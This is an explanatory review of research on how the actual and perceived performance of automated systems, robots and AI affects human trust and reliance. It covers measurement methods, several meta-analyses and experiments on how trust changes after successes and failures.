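# How the performance of automated systems and robots affects trust and reliance

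## What are trust, reliance and performance, and how are they measured?

Automation is the use of a machine, usually a computer, to do something that a person used to do. For example, an autopilot holds a course, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm, and a scanner marks a suitcase as suspicious. In most such cases, a person can still choose to act on the machine's output, check it first, or do the job by hand. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), human-robot interaction and the psychology of advice taking have studied how people make that choice. They have repeatedly found that people tend to trust and use systems that they believe perform well.

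"Trust", "use" and "perform" can each mean several things, and studies that seem to contradict one another have often measured different things.

### Trust and what it rests on

Sheridan (2019) pointed out in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* that researchers have never settled on a single definition of trust. The definition they cite most often for machines comes from Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another human being, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Both conditions matter because someone who can already see that an answer is right has no need to trust its source, and someone with nothing to lose takes no risk by accepting it.

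Lee and See chose the word "attitude" deliberately. A widely used definition from organisational research describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and some researchers equate trust with the act of depending on someone. Lee and See instead treat these as separate steps, in which beliefs about a system influence a person's attitude towards it, the attitude influences their intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

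Lee and See name three kinds of information on which trust can rest. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has proved. Process is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the user is putting it to that use. For example, a lorry driver might use a navigation system made for cars. Its routes have been quick all year (performance), and the driver knows that it uses live traffic data (process), but nobody designed it to avoid low bridges (purpose). People also infer one kind of information from another, for instance when they guess from a run of good results that the method is sound. According to Lee and See, trust that rests on only one kind tends to be fragile, while trust that rests on several can survive occasional poor performance.

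Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, because trust requires a partner who can have good will or honour a commitment. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) grants that this may be right but argues that it leaves the psychological question open, because people do treat AI systems as something they can trust. In one study it cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That seems a sufficient reason to keep the word in studies of behaviour.

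### From actual performance to reliance

Suppose a program that reads X-ray images finds 95 of every 100 fractures. That is its actual performance. A doctor who saw it miss two fractures last week may guess that it finds 80, and that guess is its perceived performance. Trust is her feeling that the program will, or won't, help her with the next patient. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the program's reading without looking at the image herself.

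Any of the links between these four can fail. For example, users may think a good system is bad or a bad one is good. Everett and colleagues make the same distinctions but use the terms actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, and their "trustworthiness" also includes whether a system seems honest and well-meaning. They argue that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program trust into it, because trust comes from the impressions people form. Observers can disagree even about how accurate a system is, although accuracy should be its most objective feature.

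Hoff and Bashir, whose review Sheridan describes, sort the influences on trust into the user's disposition, the situation and what the user has learned. Workload, risk and the user's self-confidence, or belief in their ability to do the task unaided, then affect whether trust leads to reliance. A nervous new pilot and a veteran may trust the same autopilot equally, but the veteran may still fly by hand more often. Such factors are one reason the correlation between trust and reliance is often weak.

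### Hits, misses and false alarms

Reliability, the share of cases that a system gets right, is the usual measure of actual performance. It doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error that a system watching for problems can make. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no problem, and a miss is a problem that raises no alarm. The system's correct responses are hits, when it raises an alarm about a real problem, and correct rejections, when there is no problem and it stays silent.

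To see why the distinction matters, suppose a warning system checks an engine 1,000 times and the engine has a fault during 20 of those checks.

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Silence | 2 misses | 931 correct rejections |

The system is right 949 times in 1,000, a reliability of about 95%. When it stays silent, it is right 99.8% of the time. But only 18 of its 67 alarms are real, so a crew that responds to every alarm will find nothing wrong nearly three times out of four. This happens more because faults are rare than because the sensor is crude. A system that never sounded an alarm would score 98% on the same data, so reliability can be a misleading measure. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) observed that designers often overlook this base rate when they decide how sensitive to make an alarm, and that false alarms commonly lead people to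 stop using a system.

Users also have two ways of depending on such a system. Compliance is acting when it raises an alarm, and reliance on silence is taking no action because it has raised none. The engine crew might sensibly rely on silence a lot and comply with alarms rather little. Many authors call reliance on silence simply "reliance", which can be confused with the broader sense of acting on a system's advice or leaving a task to it.

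### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely it follows differences in capability. A user with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Their term specificity refers to whether the user trusts the right parts of the system at the right times. A driver with high specificity trusts a car's lane-keeping but not its automatic parking, and trusts the lane-keeping less in snow.

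Misuse and disuse, terms from Parasuraman and Riley, are the corresponding failures of behaviour. Misuse is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and disuse is relying on it less than its performance warrants. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for when managers and designers automate a job without considering what is left for the people around it.

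Calibration is hard to measure because trust is usually rated on a seven-point scale and reliability is given as a percentage, and nobody can say which rating corresponds to 90% reliability. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking users to estimate the system's reliability as a percentage, but this measures perceived performance rather than trust. They can also count how often people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, but this measures reliance.

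### Asking people

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty measures of trust in use. The most common was a questionnaire that researchers had written for their own study, often a single question such as "how much do you trust this system?" Such questions are quick, and an experimenter can repeat them dozens of times during a task, but results from one homemade question are hard to compare with results from another.

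The most popular established questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. The team wanted to base the scale on what people mean by "trust" rather than on a theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words had to do with trust and suggested others. Another 120 people rated the resulting 96 words, some judging how close each was to trust and others how close it was to distrust. The two sets of ratings were almost exact opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, and the team concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension. Thirty more people compared the highest-rated words in pairs, and the team used the resulting clusters to write twelve statements. Five are negative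 ("The system is deceptive") and seven are positive ("I am confident in the system"). Users rate each statement from 1 to 7.

Two decades of use have exposed several weaknesses in the scale. The people who rated the words were not judging a machine they had used, and Jian and colleagues themselves presented the scale as a proposal that still needed validation. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), they never reported how they got from words to statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, examined whether the questionnaire itself biases people's answers and found a skew towards the positive end.

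Trust and distrust may also be separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one. A pilot, for example, may trust an autopilot to hold altitude but be wary of it on the approach. Kohn and colleagues cite research in which trust items and distrust items behave as separate factors. If the two are separate, the common practice of reverse-scoring the distrust items and adding them to the trust items combines two different things in one score.

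A problem that is probably worse for testing whether performance drives trust is that two of the twelve statements, "The system is reliable" and "The system is dependable", are about perceived performance. A strong link between believed reliability and trust on this scale therefore partly reflects people answering similar questions in similar ways. Everett and colleagues see the same overlap in many newer scales for AI, though they doubt that researchers can fully separate trust from perceived performance, or should always want to.

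In 2017, Chancey and colleagues adapted an older set of questions about trust in computers to score the three parts of Lee and See's framework separately. Items on perceived reliability measure performance, items on understandability measure process, and items on faith in the system measure purpose. The choice of questionnaire matters, since students who filled in both this one and Jian's after the same flight-simulator tasks had only weakly related scores on the two.

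All questionnaires either interrupt the task, which can change it, or come after it and depend on participants' memory. An average taken at the end also hides any collapse and recovery of trust during the task.

### Watching people

Behaviour can be recorded without interrupting people, and it is what ultimately matters. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the system's advice, but it can badly overstate the system's influence. If a person and an aid are each right 80% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 68% of cases even if the person never sees the advice (both are right in 64% and both wrong in 4%). If the aid is right 90% of the time instead, agreement rises to 74%, still without any influence. An experimenter who compared these two aids on agreement alone would wrongly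 conclude that people follow the better one more.

Counting how often people switch to the advice removes this flaw. The person answers, sees the advice, then gives a final answer, and only cases where the first answer differed from the advice count. Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers reserve the word "compliance" for this stricter count. One drawback is that many real aids give their advice before the user has formed a view. Committing to an answer first may also make people reluctant to change it. And when the person and the aid are both good at the task, they rarely disagree, so the measure rests on few cases, which are likely to be unusually hard.

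Another measure is how often people check the system, for example by opening the raw data behind a recommendation or looking at the gauge that an alarm monitors. Frequent checking suggests low trust. But people also check less when checking takes more time or effort, and some researchers deliberately add a 30-second delay to each check. Busy operators may skip checks because they lack time, and there is some evidence that operators with too little to do check as a matter of routine. The frequency of checks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the workload.

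Kohn and colleagues note that workload complicates behavioural measures of trust in general, because someone who accepts every recommendation may trust the system or may be overloaded. Response speed is especially hard to interpret. A fast decision to accept advice usually counts as a sign of trust, but when an event requires the operator to step in, a slow response can also be a sign of trust, because they had left the job to the machine and were not ready.

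### Weight on advice

Many tasks call for a number, not a choice between options: a price, a distance, the chance of rain. For these, psychologists use the weight on advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120, the weight of advice is (120 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. The average in a typical study is between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein (2022), so people give their own first guess more weight than the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with about 17,000 participants, reports higher figures. People shifted 32% of the way toward the advice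 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

The measure improves on agreement because it shows how far advice moves a person, not just whether their final answer matches it. Its averages can mislead, however, because individual scores tend to cluster at 0 and 1, with a third group in between, as Himmelstein explains. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people ignore it and half adopt it completely. The difference matters to anyone worried about misuse.

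*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) also describes formulas of this kind as simple but prone to several measurement problems. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the experimenter has to discard the case, even though the advice may well have made the person more confident. When the two are close, small changes to the estimate produce absurd scores. For example, a first guess of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 106 give a weight of 3.

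Earlier research discussed in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* suggests that people who receive several opinions ignore those furthest from their own and average the rest. A low weight on advice may therefore mean that the adviser seemed poor, or only that this piece of advice seemed far-fetched. Two systems with the same reputation can get different weights simply because one gave advice further from people's own estimates.

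## How much does performance matter compared with other influences on trust?

People trust or distrust a machine for many reasons besides how well it works. It may look friendly or explain its decisions, a colleague may have recommended it, and some people are more trusting than others. Since 2011, several research teams have tried to measure how much each reason matters. The earliest work found that performance mattered most, but later work with far more data has made that finding less certain.

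### Three layers of trust

*Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers, covering January 2002 to June 2013. In each study, people worked with an automated system towards some goal, and the researchers measured how trust, or behaviour related to trust, varied with another factor. Hoff and Bashir sorted the possible influences on trust into three layers.

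Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, and it varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task, the complexity of the system, the user's workload and mood, and what the user stands to gain or lose. Learned trust comes from what the user knows about the particular system. The user has some of that knowledge before first use, for example from the system's reputation or from a similar product. The user gains the rest during use, and Hoff and Bashir call the resulting trust dynamic learned trust.

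Performance belongs mainly to the learned layer of trust, first as what the user expects and then as what the user sees. On her first day with a new infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs into a vein at a set rate, a nurse can judge it only by her general feelings about machines and what her colleagues say about it. After a month she has watched it work hundreds of times, and its record should count for more than her disposition. Many experiments measure people's trust within an hour of introducing them to an unfamiliar system, when personality and first impressions can influence trust the most.

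A map of this kind shows where performance fits but not how much it matters. Researchers compare the size of different influences using meta-analysis, which puts the results of separate studies on a common scale and averages them.

### How performance came out on top

The meta-analyses of trust report effects as correlations (r) or standardised differences (d). A correlation shows how closely two measurements go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and is negative when one falls as the other rises. A standardised difference suits experiments that compare groups, such as when one group gets a better robot than another. It is the gap between the groups' average trust scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By a common convention, an r of about 0.25 or a d of about 0.5 is a medium effect, and an r of 0.4 or a d of 0.8 is a large one.

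*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) contains the result people cite most often for the importance of performance. It divides the influences on trust into those from the robot, the human and the environment, and then splits the robot's into performance and attributes. Performance included reliability, predictability, failure rate and false alarms. Attributes included the robot's personality, its resemblance to a human and how close it was to the person.

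| Influence on trust | Correlational studies (r) | Experiments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Human factors | 0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.47 (5 studies) |

Performance has the highest figure in both columns. If trust scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means the average person with the better-performing robot trusted it more than about 76% of the people with the worse one did. For a difference in attributes, the figure is about 68%.

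Hancock and colleagues describe two military robots that illustrate how performance affects trust. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. Another robot, SWORD, went to Iraq in 2007 in full working order, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

The experimental figure for performance deserves more caution than it usually gets, because it rests on only two studies, Ross (2008) and Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010). Their results agree closely (0.71 and 0.74) and they had 554 participants in total, so the effect is probably real, but two studies can't show how it varies across robots and tasks. The numbers also don't clearly show that performance matters more than attributes. The margin of error for attributes runs from 0.28 to 0.65, and its upper end is close to 0.71 even before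 allowing for error in the performance figure.

The two columns also differ on attributes. A d can be converted into an approximate r, and for two groups of equal size, the d of 0.71 for performance corresponds to an r of about 0.33, almost exactly the correlational result. But the d of 0.47 for attributes corresponds to an r of about 0.23, while the correlational studies put it at 0.03. The often-quoted contrast between 0.34 and 0.03 therefore makes a robot's appearance and manner look less important than they do in the experiments, and there were more experiments on attributes than on performance.

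The strength of the link between performance and trust varied widely across the five correlational studies of performance. Sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing different people, explained only about 3% of the variation. Something else, perhaps the type of robot or the way the researchers measured trust, explained the rest.

Hancock and colleagues excluded research on decision aids, because a robot moves about and acts on the world while a decision aid only advises. Their result therefore doesn't cover the alarms, scanners and diagnostic programs that most of the older research on automation had studied. Their longer report for the US Army, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), reports that only 19 of 168 articles remained after exclusions. Of the others, 78 were about trust in something other than a robot, 42 reported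 no data, 23 didn't measure trust as an outcome and 6 gave too few statistics.

The low figures for human factors are the least reliable in the table. The experimental average of −0.02 comes from two studies with listed results of +0.01 and −0.88. Those results average −0.02 only if the second study is given almost no weight, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that training, workload, self-confidence or personality were unimportant, because so few studies had looked at them. They also noted that nearly all the studies had asked people about their trust only once, after a single interaction.

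### What later analyses changed

Five years later, a team that included some of the same researchers extended the analysis to other kinds of automation in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016). The new analysis covered 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. For factors related to the automation, the average group difference was 0.53 (measured as g, a version of d corrected for small samples) and the average correlation was 0.41. For factors related to the human, the averages were 0.49 and 0.16.

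In experiments, human factors had gone from having no measurable effect on trust to having nearly the same effect as the machine. In the correlations, the machine was still much more strongly correlated with trust than human factors were. The automation category covers a system's features as well as how well it works, so 0.53 isn't a figure for performance alone. There were still too few studies of the environment to calculate an average.

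*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) returned to robots with another decade of research. It found significant influences in all three categories, including several that the 2011 analysis could not establish. Human factors had probably seemed unimportant in 2011 because there were too few studies, as the earlier paper suggested.

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023) then applied the same three categories to 65 articles on AI, including chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Reliability predicted trust, but so did anthropomorphism (how human-like a system seems) and every broad category they tested. They pointed out that some of these influences have nothing to do with how well the AI performs. In principle, a company could therefore make people trust its product more without improving it. In *Trust in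 AI*, a talk to the US National Academies about these findings, Hancock (2021) warned that designers could use the model to raise trust "even in malevolent systems".

In the same talk he said that reliability was still critical to trust in AI, and he called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare". A list of statistically significant predictors doesn't show which influence is strongest. A result is significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, which gives some confidence that an influence exists, but even a weak influence can be significant if enough people take part.

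### The largest comparison so far

Yu's (2025) doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, includes a meta-analysis of 592 effect sizes, all converted to correlations, from 120 studies in 104 articles. The search for articles ended in April 2023, before much academic work on generative AI such as ChatGPT had appeared, so the results describe people's reactions to earlier systems.

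| Influence | Average correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 8 |
| Attitude towards technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 8 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 9 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 23 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 27 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 66 |
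| General tendency to trust | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 | 12 |
| Performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 68 |
| Age | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 | 22 |

Social influence here is the user's impression that people who matter to them think they should use the AI. Transparency is how well the user can see the rules and logic behind the AI's output.

Performance ranked first in 2011 but is near the bottom of this selection. Its correlation with trust is about the same as transparency's and slightly lower than anthropomorphism's, though the intervals overlap. The transparency result has some independent support from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), which combined 90 studies and also found a moderate positive correlation between trust and how well an AI system's decisions can be explained.

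Yu reports two kinds of interval. One is the confidence interval, which shows how precisely the studies estimate the average correlation. For performance, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.30, so the average correlation is almost certainly above zero. More studies would make this interval narrower.

A credibility interval shows how much the true correlation varies between settings. Yu's 80% credibility interval for the correlation between performance and trust is −0.09 to 0.56, so in the middle 80% of settings the link ranges from slightly negative to strong. More studies would not narrow this range, because it reflects real differences between settings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about one setting in six has no positive link. For perceived ability, the interval is 0.56 to 0.85, so the link with trust is strong in nearly all the settings researchers have studied.

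This spread seems more informative than the average of 0.24. A designer who wants to know whether a more accurate product will win more trust has to look at studies of similar products and users rather than the average.

Part of the spread comes from the way Yu defined performance. The category combines accuracy and consistent behaviour, which an experimenter can set, with people's opinions of how useful or easy to use the system is. The quality of the AI's information is a separate category, although many users would surely count it as part of performance. If Yu had defined the category differently, performance might have come out higher.

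The selection of studies is a smaller worry. Yu left out 67 otherwise suitable articles because they reported too few statistics, and didn't look for unpublished work, which more often contains null results. The usual statistical checks found no sign of missing null results, and most of the averages didn't change significantly with publication year.

### Why perceived ability and performance differ so much

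Trust has a correlation of 0.70 with perceived ability and 0.24 with performance, even though a system that performs well is an able system. The difference has several causes, and some have more to do with how researchers measure things than with trust.

Studies of perceived ability usually ask the same person, in one sitting, to rate statements about ability, such as "The AI is very capable and proficient", and about trust, such as "I trust the recommendations by AI". The two answers can agree for reasons unrelated to the machine. Some people tick high numbers on every question, some are in a good mood, and many like to appear consistent. If ability and trust were unrelated, but 30% of the variation in each answer came from a shared habit of answering positively, the two answers would still have a correlation of 0.30.

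Trust questionnaires and questions about ability share some wording, which raises the correlation further. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a person who already trusts a system may assume it is good.

Researchers usually measure social influence and attitude towards technology, like perceived ability, by asking the people whose trust they are studying. This probably helps explain why all three are at the top of the table. Yu also adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires, which raised the correlation for perceived ability from 0.64 to 0.70 and for social influence from 0.50 to 0.57. The correlation for performance rose only from 0.23 to 0.24, partly because a system's accuracy needs no such adjustment when an experimenter has set it.

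Yu's comparison of study designs supports the same conclusion. Correlational studies mostly record what people already think, while in experiments researchers change something and measure the effect.

| Influence | Correlational studies | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Transparency | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Quality of interaction | 0.42 | 0.09 |

All three correlations are much lower in experiments. Yu tested these differences with a meta-regression, which checks whether a feature of the studies predicts the size of their results. Only the difference for quality of interaction was statistically significant. Still, we would expect lower correlations in experiments if having the same person answer questionnaires about both the influence and trust inflates correlations. Some of the experiments may also have measured these influences by questionnaire, so the correlations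 could be even lower in experiments that only manipulated them.

Inflation probably does not explain the whole gap, however, because a difference between a system's actual performance and people's beliefs about it would have the same effect. An experimenter may raise a system's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but participants who see only twenty of its answers may not notice. Suppose that changes in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.2 with people's beliefs about the system's ability, and that those beliefs had a correlation of 0.70 with trust. If accuracy affected trust only through belief, its correlation with trust would be 0.2 × 0.70, or 0.14, which is close to the 0.15 that Yu found in experiments. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that people could care a great deal about performance and still respond weakly to changes in it. Experiments can separate the two explanations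 by stating one level of accuracy and then letting people see another.

### Attitudes, behaviour and the size of the change

Yu also found that the correlation between performance and trust depends on what researchers count as trust. The average correlation was 0.28 for trust as an attitude (42 studies), 0.23 for intentions, and 0.14 for trusting behaviour, such as following the AI's suggestions (13 studies). Performance therefore seems to affect what people say about a system more than how they use it.

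That conclusion is plausible but not yet firm. The confidence intervals for attitudes and behaviour only just touch, at 0.19, which suggests a real difference, but the difference was not significant in the meta-regression. The two averages also come from largely different sets of studies, with different tasks and systems. If the difference is real, inflated questionnaire correlations could explain part of it, since a count of accepted suggestions doesn't depend on questionnaire answers. Differences in workload and self-confidence could explain another part.

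The effect sizes behind all of these averages depend on how large a change in performance the experimenter made. For example, trust might rise by half a point on a seven-point scale for every 10 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between individuals. An experimenter who compared a 90% accurate system with a 95% accurate one would then find a difference of a quarter of a point, or a d of about 0.2. One who compared 60% with 90% would find a difference of 1.5 points, or a d of 1.25. The two could draw very different conclusions about how much performance matters, even though people responded to accuracy in the same way in both experiments.

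Influences on trust are hard to compare because nobody can say how many percentage points of accuracy equal giving a robot a face or adding an explanation to a diagnosis. In Yu's experiments, the average effect was larger for transparency than for performance. This may be because explanations matter more to people, or because the experimenters changed the explanations more than the accuracy. The fairest test would vary explanations and accuracy in the same experiment, over the range that real products cover.

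### Is performance still the main driver?

The case for performance is strongest when "performance" means what users believe about a system's ability. Yu compared perceived ability with two other beliefs about an AI system: benevolence, meaning that it seems to want what is good for the user, and integrity, meaning that it seems to follow principles the user accepts. All three were measured by questionnaire, so the answering habits that inflate one correlation should inflate the others too. Yet ability had a correlation of 0.70 with trust, against 0.27 for benevolence and 0.20 for integrity. Some of that lead must come from overlapping wording, since trust questionnaires have more questions about competence than about kindness, but the overlap is unlikely to explain all of it, so people do seem to care most about whether a machine can do the job.

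Social influence, transparency and anthropomorphism may also affect trust partly by changing how well people think a system performs. A colleague's recommendation is evidence that a tool works. An explanation lets a doctor see that a diagnosis rests on the right part of the image, and a polished voice may make a chatbot sound more competent than it is. The meta-analyses can't show how much of these influences' effect on trust comes through perceived performance, because they average the relationship between one pair of variables at a time.

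The case for actual performance is much weaker. The 2011 result came from only a handful of robot studies. A more recent meta-analysis of robot experiments, which grouped them by how they made participants vulnerable, again found the clearest gains in trust in those that varied the robot's performance. But across AI systems generally, performance correlates with trust about as strongly, on average, as transparency does, and its effect in experiments is small and varies widely.

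On this evidence, believing that a system performs well is probably the most important reason for trusting it, at least among people's beliefs about the system. Improving a system's performance raises trust on average, but often only a little, and sometimes not at all. These conclusions are narrower than the one people usually draw from Hancock and colleagues.

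## How does trust change as a system succeeds and fails?

Trust can be thought of as a user's running estimate of how well a system will perform. Users start with some expectation, raise it when the system succeeds and lower it when the system fails. The size of each change depends on how much weight they give the latest result compared with everything before it, and on whether they give failures more weight than successes. A single rating at the end of an experiment can't show these changes, so experimenters ask people to rate their trust repeatedly while they work.

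### Faults in a simulated milk plant

In an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, participants ran a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. They could leave each of two pumps and a heater on automatic or control it by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that each participant completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

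Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault, and the drop didn't disappear on the next trial without a fault. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992), a doctoral thesis on the same kind of plant, reports that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) adds that in the 1992 experiment trust began to recover even while a fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level. Lee and Moray modeled trust after each trial with an equation based on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred.

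Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, used a similar plant but gave it lasting defects. Six male engineering students tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible. Milk that got too hot was wasted, and milk that stayed too cool went back to the start. The pump's control and the display of its flow rate could each be exact, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a changing amount, which made nine different plants.

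The students trusted the exact pump most and the pump with the changing error least. According to Jieun Lee, their trust also grew from run to run when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when the error kept changing. An operator can learn to compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by setting it slightly lower.

Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another of its functions, but not to other components. The students seem to have updated their trust in each machine separately.

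Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment in Japan with twelve male students, but excluded three from the analysis because they had let the plant crash. The other nine trusted the pump less when its display had a changing error (75 out of 100, against 83 with an accurate display). Errors in the pump's control made no significant difference to trust, although constant control errors led to lower production scores than changing ones. A second experiment, with engineering students of both sexes, gave the same result for overall trust. Nine people could easily be too few to detect an effect of control errors, although Muir and Moray had only six.

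Later experiments have given less support to one of Muir and Moray's most cited findings, that a new user's trust depends first on faith that the machine will cope with future situations, then on whether it seems dependable, and last on whether it behaves predictably. In both of Jieun Lee's experiments, trust depended most on dependability from the start. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* describes two further experiments with the plant, in which dependability was also the best initial predictor of trust. Ratings of faith, dependability and predictability are so closely correlated that the order Muir and Moray found in a sample of six may have been partly chance. The evidence that errors lower trust is much stronger than the evidence for any fixed sequence of stages.

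Trust sometimes recovers completely. Jieun Lee describes driving-simulator studies in which drivers' trust dipped when the car asked them to take over, then continued to rise as the car drove without errors. In one of them, a malfunction caused no dip among drivers who had learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and had experienced how it would respond. This makes sense if trust is an estimate, because people learn little from a failure they already expect.

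### What a single success or failure does

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults in 50 experimental trials, so the faults may have hurt trust partly because they were rare. Yang and colleagues tested a system that failed far more often. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down facts about famous people, a task meant to interfere with their memory. In each of 40 trials, they then had to say which of two pictures they had seen before.

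In each trial, the participant chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. The screen then showed whether that choice was correct, and the participant rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
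|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures changed trust more than successes did. In trials where the participant was wrong both times, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and good advice raised it by 1.6. In trials where the participant was right both times, bad advice lowered it by 3.7 and good advice raised it by 1.2. The difference therefore isn't limited to systems that rarely fail.

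Participants' own results also affected their trust in the aid. When someone's first answer was right and the aid's advice was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they took the advice and by 3.7 if they ignored it, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. That is plausible, but people may also ignore advice when they already trust the aid less, and so have less trust to lose.

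Good advice raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). Correcting a mistake is much stronger evidence of an aid's ability than agreeing with a correct answer, because it shows that the aid can do something the user can't. Bad advice also seemed to lower trust more when the participant had known the answer, but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

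*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* reports many of the same results with a harder choice. Its 35 students picked which of five images matched a reference image, saw the automation's answer and then gave a final answer, 60 times each. Trust again fell further when the final answer was wrong, and it fell most when the automation confirmed a student's wrong answer. In the memory task, such confirmation lowered trust by 4.2 points, less than when the automation led someone to abandon a right answer. False reassurance may therefore damage trust more in some tasks than in others.

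These small changes add up. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 in the group with the 70% reliable aid, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. The groups didn't differ significantly in how strongly they reacted to a single success or failure. According to Yang and colleagues, people trusted the less reliable aids less mainly because they had seen them fail more often.

### Trust as a count of successes and failures

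Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the idea of a running estimate into a model with very little arithmetic. It uses the Beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a proportion, such as how often a bent coin comes up heads. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape. Here a can be read as the user's tally of successes and b as the tally of failures, and predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

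trust = a ÷ (a + b)

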